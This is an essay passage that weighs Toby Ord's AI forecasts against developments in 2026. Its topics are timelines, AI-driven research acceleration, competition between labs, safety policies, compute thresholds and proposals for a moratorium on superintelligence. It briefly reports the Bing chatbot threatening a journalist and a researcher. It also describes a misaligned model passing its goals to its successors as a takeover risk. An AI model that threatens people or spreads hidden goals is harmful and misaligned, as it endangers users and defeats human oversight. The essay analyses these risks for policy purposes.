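Despite these doubts about scaling, Ord was not confident that advanced AI was far away. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, defining it loosely as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years.

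His main reason for such a wide range is that informed people give very different dates, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of them are wrong. Many of these people are also very unsure of their own forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting advanced AI soon, yet his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a median of 2030.

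The two medians are forecasts of different events. Kokotajlo's is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's also requires the AI to be changing the world already. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate who has never had a job, and that it could take six months to 20 years to learn what senior people know, depending on the job. This delay may account for some of the eight years between the two medians, though an AI might be able to take over the world without first learning senior jobs such as running a law firm.

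Ord gave other reasons for a later date in the same interview. Companies can't keep increasing compute by diverting chips from other uses, and nobody knows how many more benchmarks AI has to master after the current ones. If scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, the field may need new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come.

### Recursive self-improvement

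The main way all this could happen much sooner is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In July 2026 Ord thought this probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, though he found one credible. He expected thousands of researchers to hand over their work to AI gradually, starting with coding and simple experiments. The need to choose the right experiments and invent new architectures might slow progress, and he didn't think AI had shown it could do either. Even if AI could replace researchers completely, the research problems might get harder as fast as AI got better at solving them.

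*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, examines the mathematics. Economists often model the growth of AI capability *A* as

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which in practice means it rises extremely fast until something outside the model stops it. In one version, *A* is the efficiency of AI researchers running on a fixed amount of compute, and *r* = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers add when many work at once and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. So growth is explosive if λ is larger than β.

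The paper objects that these equations treat improvement as continuous, even though each AI system takes time to build the next. If that generation time has a fixed minimum, capability can still grow faster than any exponential, but it can't reach infinity in finite time. This makes the most extreme outcome less likely, but it is not very reassuring, because growth that fast could still outrun people's ability to respond.

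Ord sees four dangers even in a temporary acceleration. AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, leaving people less prepared for each new level of capability. A misaligned model that helps design its successor could pass on its goals and so corrupt every later model. Society could also lose its warning shots, because if five years of progress happen in one, the moderately dangerous systems that might have provoked new laws never get much use. Finally, a company a few months ahead could end up many years ahead in capability, which gives every company more reason to race.

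### The forecast against the evidence of 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that models can surpass human level. By July 2026 AI had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Ord told Wiblin he found this impressive because the proof connected two areas that nobody had known were related. That autumn, AI systems settled several far more famous problems. Mathematicians had failed to solve these for decades or longer, so AI had surpassed the best humans in at least one important part of mathematics.

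This is consistent with the plateau forecast as Ord worded it, because he made the plateau conditional on there being no new approach, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a new approach. But the condition held for less than a year after the talk, so the forecast was little use for predicting what models would do.

Ord said in July that proving theorems was only one layer of mathematics, and that AI hadn't yet shown it could choose interesting questions or invent a field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. He didn't claim it never would. His point about mathematics is fair, but it makes a human-level ceiling hard to test, because there may always be another layer that AI hasn't reached.

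His guess that progress would slow once models moved beyond imitation has held up less well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Some of that gain presumably came from longer and more expensive reasoning, as Ord's analysis would predict, but the new kind of training had not slowed progress.

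Pre-training recovered too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. In 2025 Ord had described the era of scaling pre-training as coming to an end, which now looks premature, at least for OpenAI. His formula may still hold for any given method, since better methods could have produced the faster fall.

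LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, so when it fixed the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary research may have arrived at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up and shouldn't last. Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

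METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on recursive self-improvement. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports the team's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that the team found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

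If this is right, AI must be helping the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, which is four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra's guess for today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally.

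The doubling is open to question. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The speed-up at Anthropic might therefore be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. METR's team agree that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, but their reasons for crediting AI with the current pace were also redacted, so outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is right.

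METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks, where Ord also expected reinforcement learning to work best, so his doubt that AI can choose research directions or learn jobs without clear answers still stands. His case for expecting these limits to slow AI research soon is now weaker, because AI seems to have sped up the work a great deal without first overcoming them. Someone who shared Ord's forecast in March 2026 should now give more probability to its early years. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The case for an earlier date is much weaker if the acceleration was a one-off gain.

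## Racing between companies and states, and how governments responded

A faster pace is more dangerous if companies can't slow down when they need to, and Ord thought in 2024 that competition was making it harder for them to do so. He argued that language models need so much compute that nobody can run a leading lab as a nonprofit any more, or as a rich company's side project. Labs that had been fairly academic and cautious came to depend on corporate partners for compute, and in return the partners wanted products quickly and more control over the research.

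OpenAI and DeepMind raced each other in the years after *The Precipice* came out, and Anthropic joined them. These were fairly small groups, but in 2023 the race spread to the world's largest companies. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI early and used its lead to go after Google's search business. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this suddenly put a trillion-dollar company's main source of income at stake.

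Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was powerful and badly misaligned. It threatened revenge on a journalist for writing a negative story about it and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. It could also find out whether a user had criticised it in other conversations. Ord called it the first example of an AI system that turned on its own users. Microsoft got the threats under control and then had a real competitor to Google's search engine. Google responded by merging its two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, and having them build ever larger language models and put them straight into products.

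Bing is good evidence that a company in a hurry will release a model it doesn't understand. It is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because the chatbot couldn't carry out its threats and Microsoft could correct it afterwards. Ord was concerned about more capable models, where he expected the same competitive pressure to push labs into riskier releases, turn companies against helpful regulation, and make it much harder for a lab to stop if its systems became too dangerous.

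### Releases, lobbying and the emergency brake

The record on releases is mixed, but companies have taken some steps that a simple race to the bottom would not have produced. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising stricter safeguards once a model passed certain levels of capability. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. In May 2025 Anthropic began using stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers.

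However, the pace of development has made it hard to know what the safeguards need to cover. Anthropic says its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to assess the risk, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

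Companies have also resisted regulation, though not quite in the way Ord expected. He thought the pressure would come from big technology companies, which he believed understood the risks less well than the labs did. But in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI pointed to lobbying led by OpenAI's own executives through Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry, though he also thought OpenAI's latest policy document was a real improvement, with good ideas on auditing and incident reporting.

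The clearest evidence is that on 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but some stronger ones, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

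The old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

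Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later became more positive. They think it's better for a company to admit its limits than to go on making a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, and a report in which it calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release won't have the same effect.

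Ord's prediction holds up well here. Anthropic, which had made the best-known promise to stop, withdrew it and gave competition as a main reason. But the pressure it described came from rival developers, not from the corporate partners in Ord's argument, so a lab with no such partner would still have faced it.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic argues that a careful company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The careful company would also fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that a single company cannot build some of the strongest safeguards. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible"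 and will probably require help from the national security community.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, defends competition more broadly, saying that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. It adds that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

Anthropic's argument requires that a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful, and that this benefit outweighs what the company adds to the race. There is some evidence for the first condition. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with policies like Anthropic's, and say these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The second condition is much harder to establish. Every leading company can say that its rivals would be worse, and if they all act on this reasoning,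 none will stop, even if all of them would prefer to. Williams and Freund conclude that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

By 2026 lab leaders were saying they might slow down together. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development.

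OpenAI's November essay went further. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that the limits could loosen as human capabilities improve and confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows.

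These statements make an agreement more likely than it was in 2024, but a promise to stop if everyone else does requires no sacrifice until somebody organises the agreement. Companies can't easily organise one among themselves without a measure they all trust and some way to catch cheating, so much depends on governments.

### What became of the measures of 2022 and 2023

Ord's good news in 2024 was about governments and public opinion. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, joined many other prominent figures in stating that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, soon made a similar statement. That autumn President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of frontier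 AI, and 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Britain and the United States then each launched an AI safety institute. Ord called these changes an amazing shift for just 16 months.

Governments later changed or dropped several of the official measures. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The summits continued under new names, as the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. The British and American governments also removed "safety" from the names of their institutes. The British one, now the AI Security Institute, still works on the dangers Ord had in mind, and in December 2025 it warned of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". The American export controls are still in force, though the government has loosened some and tightened others.

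Public demands have grown since the extinction statement, which had no legal force. In late 2025 a coalition that included Nobel laureates, policymakers and faith leaders called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, wants Britain to lead negotiations for an international moratorium. He cites as precedents the nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified.

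Most of the binding rules came after the period Ord described. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. None of these laws caps how capable a company's models may be. Britain had not passed a comparable law when Hunt wrote in February 2026.

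The United States still had no equivalent federal law in June 2026, when several proposals arrived in the same week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a White House executive order on AI innovation and security, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and an OpenAI blueprint that would base a federal framework on the laws of California and New York and on SB 315 in Illinois. Four months earlier, Anthropic had complained that safety discussions had yet to gain much traction at the federal level. By July, Axios' *First look* was describing the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety.

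It's hard to say how much any of this should lower Ord's estimate, because his 1 in 6 for all existential risks already assumed that people would respond once AI alarmed them. Laws that make companies describe their precautions are about the response one would expect, or perhaps a little less. He was right to call the new interest good, but much of the policy he pointed to was easy for the next government to undo.

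### Why compute thresholds are weakening

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal rule applies to a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. Biden's order used 10^26, and so does SB 53, together with a test of the company's revenue. Thresholds let a regulator pick out a handful of powerful models and leave everyone else alone, but this works only while training compute is a good guide to what a model can do.

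Inference scaling makes training compute a worse guide to a model's performance, because extra compute at the time of use can make up for less training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. Its training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold, but its performance matches that of a model trained with a hundred times the threshold.

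Adding up all the compute a company uses wouldn't solve this. If a company with 100 million ordinary users gave one more user a million times the usual inference, the total would rise by only 1%, and the training figure wouldn't change. That user might be the company itself, doing important work on a model nobody else can run that way. Ord compares the old approach to regulating automatic weapons as a class of object, whereas inference scaling would require regulators to watch what people do with the object.

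Ord has become less pessimistic about thresholds. His first paper on the subject, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argued that inference scaling could derail their use, and he told 80,000 Hours that he didn't think anyone could overcome the problem. By October 2025 he was writing only that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds. Extra inference often stops helping, and the most capable models will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train.

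MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on certain benchmarks, reasoning models performed as well as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. A regulator could offset a fixed gain of that size by lowering the threshold tenfold, which is the difference between California's figure and the EU's. A growing gain would be much harder to offset, because each further cut would bring in more harmless models. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the research literature is settling on a compromise, in which training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own.

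Ord considers several fixes. Regulators could test models with a large inference budget, and the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account. A law could add a lower threshold for models specially trained to reason at length, though this would make a simple rule less clear. Regulators could also judge models directly by their capabilities, which the AI Act allows but SB 53 does not.

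Regulators can't oversee a model if they don't know it exists. The EU AI Act's compute threshold counts inference that a company uses during training, but oversight begins only when the company puts the model on the EU market. A company could therefore make its best internal model much more capable without telling anyone. Ord thinks it would be very valuable to make companies disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them soon. Anthropic's new risk reports provide some of this information, because they cover internal models that add significant risk. But Anthropic decides which models qualify, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

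Ord also told 80,000 Hours that governments could still exert some control if they knew where the chips were and made cloud providers check who their customers are. In October he was more doubtful about this too. Training has mostly needed one enormous data centre, but a company can spread inference over many smaller ones, so monitoring and export controls are likely to work less well. Huge data centres also need electricity, which has given governments another source of leverage. Ord complained that the US government seemed to have fast-tracked power projects without asking for much in return, when it could have demanded more openness about internal models.

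### Rivalry with China

Ord's 2024 talk dealt with rivalry between states mainly through the export controls, which he saw as a major sign that the United States was serious about controlling access to compute. Counting them simply as good governance is somewhat odd, because they slow one competitor without restraining the American companies whose race he was worried about.

The controls may not slow China for long. Ord wrote in March 2026 that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the controls may well have backfired by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He said the White House had considered this while drafting them but was focused on shorter timelines. By 2035 China might also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, so on his forecast this part of the good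 news is doubtful.

Ord is more critical of the idea that the United States should reach superintelligence first and use it to disarm or dominate China. If American companies were close to a technology that could make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong incentive to attack before they finished. Strategists have long worried about missile defence for the same reason. Ord objects that plans to get there first often leave out how the other side would respond if it saw them succeeding.

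### A moratorium and a treaty

By July 2026 Ord was arguing for a moratorium on superintelligence. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that he prefers this to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium stays in force until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He doesn't yet know exactly where to draw the line, but it could be a ceiling on capability, a limit on how much capability may rise each year, or a cap on the compute that companies spend on using AI to do AI research.

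Ord argues that people who impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He also thinks Silicon Valley, or even the West, shouldn't decide whether to build superintelligence before most of the world has seriously considered it, and that building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

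The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made a milder proposal the same month. It wants the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries would approach it slowly and share nearly everything except the model weights. This plan assumes that superintelligence will eventually arrive, while Ord's leaves open whether anyone should build it.

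Ord grants that a moratorium could backfire. It might provoke a backlash. Chips could pile up while it lasted, and many companies and countries could end up just below the limit, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended. He replies that people might instead get used to a long moratorium, investors might stop betting on superintelligence, and it might become easier to maintain the moratorium each year. To limit stockpiling, governments could also restrict the handful of companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment.

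The reply about equipment is a good one because so few companies make it. Companies gathering just below the moratorium's limit are a harder problem. If the moratorium has no end date, nobody can prepare for the day it ends, but a company just below the limit could still cross it secretly. The first to do so might gain a large lead if AI then sped up its own development, so whoever enforces the moratorium would have to detect violations quickly.

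Ord says that many of the people who think this makes an agreement with China impossible have spent less than a day on the question. His favourite precedent comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bombers and needed to prove that they had done it. Someone worked out that they could saw the planes in half on the runway and pull the halves apart so that the other side's spy planes could see. For AI, he suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, or having both sides destroy equal amounts of computing capacity.

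Chips are easier to hide than bombers, and Ord acknowledges that nobody knows how many have been smuggled into China. Better algorithms would also gradually offset any cut in the number of chips. If they reduce the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as in the estimate Ord has cited, it would take them about eight months to make up for the loss of half of all chips. A treaty would therefore need to keep tightening its limits, or to cover research as well as hardware.

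Ord expects the politics to get easier as AI improves. Now people have to extrapolate to see the danger, but closer to superintelligence they will only need to look at what existing systems can do. Leaders who believe their own families and countries are threatened will then have a selfish reason to agree. This seems plausible if progress is gradual. But if AI research accelerates sharply, governments may not see the danger in time, and Ord concedes that an immediate deal on recursive self-improvement may be harder to reach.

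He also puts a lot of hope in moral norms among researchers, similar to those he wants for protecting legible reasoning. He says that someone who assumed people only follow their interests would have had trouble predicting that men in England would share the vote with women, which they did partly because it was right. If researchers came to see work on superintelligence as deeply wrong, governments would have fewer determined people to stop. But such a norm would have to overcome a moral argument as well as a financial one. A researcher who accepts Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier can believe that building these systems is the responsible thing to do, and few people ever felt that way about cloning humans.
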